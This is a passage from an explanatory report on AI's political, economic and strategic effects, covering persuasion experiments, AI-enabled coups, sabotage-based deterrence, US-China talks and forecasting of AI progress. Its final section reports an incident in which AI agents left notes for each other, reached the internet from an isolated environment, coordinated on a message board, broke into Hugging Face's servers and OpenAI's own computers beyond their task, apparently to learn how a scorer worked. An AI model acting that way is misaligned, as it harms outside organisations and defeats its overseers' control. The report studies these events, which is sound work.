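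Robots could have had this effect by moving only about four voters in a thousand from one candidate to the other, because Trump won each of those states by less than 0.8 percentage points. The calculation assumes that everything else about the election would have stayed the same, including where and how the candidates campaigned. A comparison of places can't show whether the people who switched had lost work themselves or were worried neighbours of those who had.

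Imports from China had a similar but less uniform effect. David Autor and colleagues, in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), studied American elections from 2000 to 2016. Counties more exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Republican candidate for president. But in elections to Congress, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those without a white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive.

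An economic shock can therefore push voters apart, which makes it hard to guess who would benefit politically from AI. Robots and imports hit factory towns, while the jobs most exposed to language models are office jobs, often in large cities with different politics.

### Public opposition to AI

Americans were wary of AI well before it caused any large job losses. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of adults said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

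The most effective opposition has been local and has targeted data centres. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and lost farmland, so many would object to a similar building that had nothing to do with AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals exaggerate the opponents' success somewhat, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer may have had other reasons to drop one.

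By late 2026 the dispute had reached national politics, and expectations of slower construction after the midterm elections had contributed to November's fall in technology shares. Some politicians want to go much further than slowing construction. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has promised to oppose rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. If the parties keep moving apart, American policy could change sharply after each election, which is part of Barak's "hot mess".

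There has been some violence against people and property linked to AI. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The same month, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several self-driving taxis in June 2025, but they were protesting against immigration raids, so the taxis may just have been convenient targets.

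These were isolated incidents. By comparison, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, in a country with a small fraction of America's present population. The data centre disputes are better evidence of broad opposition, and most have gone through planning meetings, courts and elections, as they should in a stable democracy.

### Persuasion at machine speed

Politicians and campaigners compete to steer public anger, and AI could make this much cheaper. The most thorough test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The study, first posted in June 2026, covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations.

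In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the randomly chosen ones, whose top performers got £10. The debaters included four world champions and helped choose the topics.

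| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI that beat them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their gap comes from a separate experiment, so the last row isn't exactly comparable with the others. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

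AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

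In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

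As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign persuades 5% of the electorate to have one of these conversations just before polling day, and a 12.9-point change in attitude makes 12.9% of them switch to its candidate. That would move about 0.6% of the electorate, enough to change the result in all three states that decided the 2016 election. If the conversations took place the previous winter, they would move about 0.1%. Both figures are generous, because people change their minds about a policy more easily than they change their vote. A campaign would also struggle to get 5% of voters to spend 14 minutes texting it unless it paid them.

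The other side could also use AI, and the two efforts might largely cancel out. The companies that supply the models could then have the most influence, because they decide which positions their systems will argue for. A more immediate risk is continuous persuasion. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so an effect that fades within months could be renewed before it disappears. None of these experiments tested such repeated conversations.

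### Officials who can refuse

A government that fails to persuade people can still try to force them, but it needs officials, police and soldiers to carry out its orders. Those people can refuse, but Barak fears that AI systems wouldn't. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

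Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If obedient AI systems do 16 of the 20 jobs, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Real officials influence one another, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but involving far fewer people would make secrecy and obedience easier to achieve.

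In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because it could replace the many people whose help coups have always needed. They worry in particular about AI systems that are loyal to one leader or have secret loyalties.

AI could also make politics more stable. A developer could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and a system that did so reliably would be a better check than an official who is afraid and has a family to support. It could also keep a complete record of the orders it received. But copies of the same model would tend to make the same decision, so whoever could retrain the model could remove thousands of refusals at once. The protection would then depend on who controls the training and who is allowed to inspect the result.

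No democracy has handed over its police or civil service to AI on this scale, so the argument can't be checked against past cases. Governments would also need AI reliable enough for the work, and that would probably take longer to develop for policing than for office work. Still, a government can recover from a riot within weeks, and this mechanism could do more lasting damage because voters may not get another chance to remove a leader who no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

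### Why a state might act before it falls behind

War is so destructive that two governments could usually both do better by agreeing beforehand on the settlement they expect it to produce. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes can't. One reason is the commitment problem. A state that expects to become weaker may attack early because its rival can't credibly promise restraint after becoming stronger.

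Suppose countries A and B both want to control a region worth 100 to either of them in the long run. Each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. A would have a 60% chance of winning today, but B has an AI programme that will cut A's chance to 20% by next year.

- If A fights now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30.
- If A waits, B can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war next year, so B won't accept any deal that leaves A with more than 30.
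- Splitting the region's value 55 to 45 in A's favour would be better for both than fighting now. But next year B could get more by going back on the deal, and A knows this.

A therefore attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood the other and a better outcome exists for both. In general, if the region is worth *V*, A's chance of winning falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, A does better by fighting now whenever

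(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

In the example, 40 is greater than 20. If the war cost each side 25, the right-hand side would be 50 and there would be room for a peaceful deal.

This is mildly reassuring about war between nuclear powers, because the damage would be enormous. It is less reassuring about more limited ways of holding a rival back, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and blockades. The less an action harms the state that takes it, the smaller the expected loss of power that would justify it, although even a limited action can start a destructive war if the other side retaliates.

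Beliefs about AI progress can affect the risk of conflict as much as the progress itself. If A thought B's programme had a 30% chance of working, A's expected loss from waiting would be 0.3 × 40 = 12, and it would do better to wait. If A thought the chance was 60%, the expected loss would be 24, and it would attack. So a company that announces that AGI is a year away could make conflict more likely even if it is wrong.

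The example leaves out a lot. B could solve the problem by giving A something up front that is worth at least 20 and that B can't take back. AI leads could also be short, since software is easier to steal or copy than an army. A state that expects to catch up soon has less reason to panic. The danger is greatest when a government believes that its rival's lead will be large and permanent.

### RAND's five problems and deterrence by sabotage

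That belief is central to how some American strategists think about AGI. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, set out five problems that AGI could create for national security:

- it could produce a "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive military advantage, for instance through cyberattacks;
- it could shift economic and military power between countries more gradually;
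- it could help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
- AI systems could themselves act in ways that threaten global security;
- the pursuit of AGI, or a world that has it, could be unstable.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could provide the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. A rival government would face the same question with much less information.

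Mitre has stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of one of his talks. For example, a government that rushes to build a wonder weapon before its rival could give the rival a reason to attack first. The list is a guide to what governments should plan for and doesn't estimate how likely each problem is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a later collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer.

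In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose using the threat of early action to keep the peace. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try.

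In the earlier example, A wouldn't need to start a war if it could easily stop B's programme. Knowing this, B might never try to gain such an advantage. To keep any attack limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be clear about how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states would know when to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead requires a state to strike before its rival succeeds, based on what spies can learn about the rival's software. The state could miss a breakthrough that needed little extra computing power, or bomb a data centre that was doing nothing unusual.

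In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor provides some support for this view. The attack didn't start a wider war, but research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that it pushed Iraq into a more serious, secret weapons programme. A government that expected attacks on its data centres could hide the centres or spread the work among many smaller ones, which would make its progress even harder to monitor.

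MAIM makes most sense if powerful AI needs enormous data centres that take years to build, because satellites can see those, and much less if the decisive advances happen in software. A state that doubted it could detect or stop a later breakthrough would have more reason to attack now, so the policy could worsen the commitment problem in the situation it is meant for.

### The US–China dialogue

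The United States and China, the two governments most likely to be in this position, have started to talk. China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in May 2026, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first session took place during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

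On 25 and 26 September the two governments announced that the talks would continue and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they couldn't agree on what to call it. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which were nearly identical apart from the name. The White House used "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI Dialogue".

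A channel like this could matter if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. The victim would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such unauthorised access was likely to trigger a warning. But each country would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

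Progress since then has been modest. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he still hoped to build the channel and exchange standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Eight days later Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

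The understanding covers more than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which applied only to decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because human involvement could mean that a commander approves every strike or just the start of a campaign. The governments haven't published any rules or a way for each to check that the other is following them.

China and the United States scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

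Talks like these can reduce the risk of war by mistake, because they let one government explain an accident before the other retaliates. They do much less to solve the commitment problem, because a hotline doesn't make promises of future restraint more believable. The United States is still trying to preserve its lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. That belief makes China less willing to accept limits, but it may also make it less likely to do anything desperate.

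## Why would rapid progress make the future harder to predict?

Governments judge how much to fear a rival's AI programme by how fast they think it is moving, and investors and students have to guess the pace of AI progress when they choose shares or degrees. Rapid progress makes these guesses less reliable for three reasons. A small error in the estimated rate of growth compounds into a large error in the predicted result. AI's abilities develop unevenly, so it is hard to predict from overall progress which jobs will be affected first or which dangers will appear first. And important decisions can come up before institutions have learned from earlier ones.

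### How a small error about speed compounds

METR tracks AI progress using time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. AI usually finishes these tasks much faster than people do, so the time horizon isn't how long a model can work alone (METR, 2026).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several estimates of how quickly the best models' horizons double. The estimate is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but only 89 days for the period since 2024. If a horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. Over two years, or 730 days, the two estimates give

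2^(730/89) ≈ 295 and 2^(730/196) ≈ 13

Two forecasters could therefore agree that growth is exponential, use figures from the same organisation, and still make two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of about 22. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. After two years of growth at the slower rate, the horizon would be about 70 hours, or just under two working weeks. At the faster rate, it would be about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

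The ratio between the forecasts doubles every 163 days, so they differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and more than 100 after three. A compromise estimate still leaves a wide range. Since 2023 the doubling time has been 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies anything from 23-fold to 113-fold growth over two years.

It isn't obvious which rate to use. The longer series has more data, while the shorter one better reflects how companies build models now. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives one reason to be careful with the faster rate. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models went through most of that easier range in 2024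 and early 2025, which may have made recent progress look faster than it was.

Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

The growth rate could also change, especially if AI speeds up its own development. If the next doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings would fit into 120/0.1 = 1,200 days. If each took 15% less time, they would fit into 800 days. That difference of five percentage points moves the end date by more than a year, although some limit would stop a real process before it reached infinity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point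 about forecasts of superintelligence in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The latest evidence on acceleration points in two directions. On 5 November METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI. Two weeks later OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

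### Abilities that arrive out of order

Even a perfect forecast of average AI progress would leave a lot unknown, because success varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Few people would have guessed that order from the average, even though these are all jobs within one company.

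Training methods explain some of the unevenness. Companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

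It is hard to predict a model's abilities from broad measures of its quality. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from those later stages. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

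The order in which AI gains capabilities can matter as much as the speed. If AI learned to repair security flaws a year before it could find and exploit them, hospitals would have time to prepare. In the reverse order, the same total progress could expose them to a year of damaging attacks.

Tests are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with records of how companies use AI internally. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer METR assumes, but even a tenfold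 difference wouldn't explain all of it.

### A century of progress in a few years

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together these could increase AI's research effort 25-fold a year.
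3. AI's effort will at some point equal that of all human researchers. If the trends continue, total effort would then rise from 2 units to about 26 within a year, a 13-fold increase.
4. Much more research effort would produce much faster technological progress.

In one thought experiment, everything from 1925 to 2025 happens ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a different and much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

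If every part of society sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. But if technology advanced ten times faster, people couldn't think ten times faster to keep up, and many institutions would still have fixed schedules. It would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A law that took two years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of twenty years of technical change, and voters who went to the polls every four years would be judging forty years of change at once.

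Rapid progress would also make trial and error, the main way institutions learn, less effective. Regulators normally write better rules after an accident. If the technology involved is obsolete by the time they understand what went wrong, the lesson may not apply to its replacement. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

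### Bottlenecks

More thinking may not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Let *b* be the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten, and suppose AI makes the rest *k* times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

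1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*)

If AI does its part 100 times faster and 10% of the time is fixed, the project speeds up 9.2-fold. If 30% is fixed, it speeds up only 3.3-fold. However fast AI does its part, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/*b*, where *b* is the fixed share. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup, so it requires a fixed share below 10%. AI might reduce that share by designing better experiments or running more of them at once, but it can't shorten a ten-year trial of a drug's long-term effects to one year.

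AI research may have its own bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's finding about Anthropic rules out the strongest form of this bottleneck, in which a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain from extra research labour. But he says a shortage could slow progress later, and that some improvements may only work in ever-larger models. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that this wouldn't necessarily lead to explosive progress.

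Outsiders can't check the finding Davidson relies on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when investors become less generous, as some did in November.

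Bottlenecks make a century of progress in a decade less likely, but they don't necessarily make the future easier to predict. If mathematics and software advanced much faster while medicine and construction kept to their old pace, people would have little experience of such an uneven world to base predictions on.

### Agreements when nobody knows the payoffs

Predicting the future also means predicting what other people will do, and rapid change makes them less likely to keep agreements. Suppose two AI companies agree to test every model for three months before releasing it. Each earns 3 a year while both comply. A company that cheats earns 5 in the first year, after which the agreement collapses and both earn 1 a year. Let δ be the chance that the same business still exists the following year. Complying pays as long as

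3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. In a settled industry δ might be 0.9, so both companies would comply. If there were a 60% chance each year that a new kind of AI would make the whole business obsolete, δ would fall to 0.4 and both would do better by cheating. The agreement would also become more fragile if a breakthrough raised the first-year reward for cheating from 5 to 20, because complying would then pay only if δ was at least 0.89.

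In this example, the companies know the odds and the payoffs. People can cooperate despite a lot of risk if they agree on what the risks are, as insurers do. Cooperation is much harder if nobody knows what a lead in AI is worth, or whether a rival believes it's worth everything. A company can't tell whether such a rival has a reason to keep a promise, so it may break its own promise first as a precaution.

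Uncertainty about who will lead makes agreement easier, though. When either of two governments could lose, both have a reason to agree to share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Uncertainty about whether the rules will survive still makes agreement harder.

### More results than people can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one family of shapes. If a specialist needed 100 hours per manuscript, checking them all would take about 72,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. Important proofs can take much longer than 100 hours to check. Grigori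 Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and mathematicians weren't confident it was right until 2006, after several teams had worked on it.

Software can do part of the checking. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

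In November, before anyone could have read all of these, one of Anthropic's mathematicians said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, according to Mother Jones. Until specialists have checked the proof, other mathematicians have to decide whether to build on results that may be false.

Mathematics is the easy case because a correct proof stays correct and a computer can check it. If AI produced 722 proposals for new drugs or bank regulations in a day, no program could determine which would work.

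### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert said 2030. AI reached it in July 2025.

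People who measure AI progress have also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) that her forecast now looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, though its range included 1.3.

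Predictions about when AI will replace people have often been too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do now.

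Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved later and then earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, said in late 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than the scenario had projected and that he now expected AGI around 2030. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported, he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". A company that based its hiring on his forecasts would have changed its plans twice in about a year.

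People remember the most striking mistakes, so these examples aren't a random sample. Still, they suggest that forecasters can't correct their errors just by expecting everything to happen sooner. AI has tended to score higher than expected on tests with checkable answers, but to replace whole occupations more slowly than expected.

### Why METR struggles to measure the strongest models

To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well if the model fails at many of the longer tasks, but a model that succeeds at nearly every task provides little evidence about where the curve would cross.

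METR's task suite had 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Its estimated time horizon of 12 hours therefore had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Adding longer tasks helps, but they are expensive to create and test, and they may measure something different from shorter ones. Cotra points out that five people can't usefully split the debugging of one small error, but a team can divide a year-long project into many shorter jobs. Once AI can reliably do 80 hours of work, groups of agents might handle much larger projects, which would make a single number for task length less meaningful. She doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because people also benefit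 from understanding the whole project.

In November, METR released results on longer and more open-ended tasks in a post whose title summarizes the problem well: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results also cover only public models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it hasn't released, and METR could study them only because Anthropic gave it access. METR also says on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. Anyone outside the companies is therefore forecasting from late and incomplete information about current AI capabilities.

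### Does disagreement show that nobody knows?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a book on prediction, thinks people should take AI forecasts much less seriously. In The Irish Times, she contrasts one group's estimate of a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 with another's estimate of a 0.38% chance that it will cause extinction by 2100. She writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we probably learn little about the world from them. She also thinks they do harm, because frightened people may give power to anyone who promises safety.

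Some of that disagreement arises because the two groups considered different outcomes and dates. But forecasters disagree about identical questions too, so her objection still has force. A forecaster could reply that disagreement proves some of the forecasts are wrong, but others may still be useful. Checking forecasts against what happened can help identify the useful ones. If events that someone calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, that person's forecasts contain useful information even when other people disagree. Superforecasters earned their name through this kind of checking, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year.

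That reply is strong for forecasts of next year's unemployment rate, but weak for forecasts about 2100. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and the same superforecasters were wrong by a decade about AI's progress on the mathematics olympiad. Véliz is right that a figure like 0.38% suggests far more precision than anyone has.

But a government that ignores the forecasts and makes no preparations for rapid progress is still acting as if it were unlikely. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but he rejects both plans that would fail if it came later and plans that assume it will. If disagreement among forecasters does show ignorance, that is a reason to prepare for both early and late arrival.

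Véliz also argues that the future "doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". Forecasters would mostly agree, but this makes their record harder to judge. If a prediction of disaster in 2027 persuaded governments to slow AI down, and no disaster followed, the prediction would look foolish even if it had been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

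## Has AI already caused disruption of this kind?

No AI incident of 2026 came close to any of the usual thresholds for a catastrophe, but several showed that companies and governments couldn't rely on safeguards they had trusted. The weak job market and November's fall in technology shares are poorer evidence of disruption, because both had several causes besides AI. In the clearest cases, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to.

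The two questions about each case are how close the harm came to a catastrophe threshold, such as California's, and whether the event changed what institutions could safely assume.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August.

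The trouble started on 12 May, during training, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. Later that month, agents reached the internet from an environment that should have been cut off from it. An OpenAI team noticed both. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted the hacking tests.

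The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, and the attack then unfolded over about two weeks:

- On 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours.
- On 9 and 10 July agents broke into an application hosted by another cloud company and found login details for Hugging Face that people had exposed online.
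- From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had told the police but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had by then gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. The staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

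The victim detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found out only because the agents had moved on to its own systems.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with some of its safeguards off. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO".

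Hugging Face's investigators, who could see only what happened on their own systems, thought the agents were after the test's answers. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the hidden data, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so hacking Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

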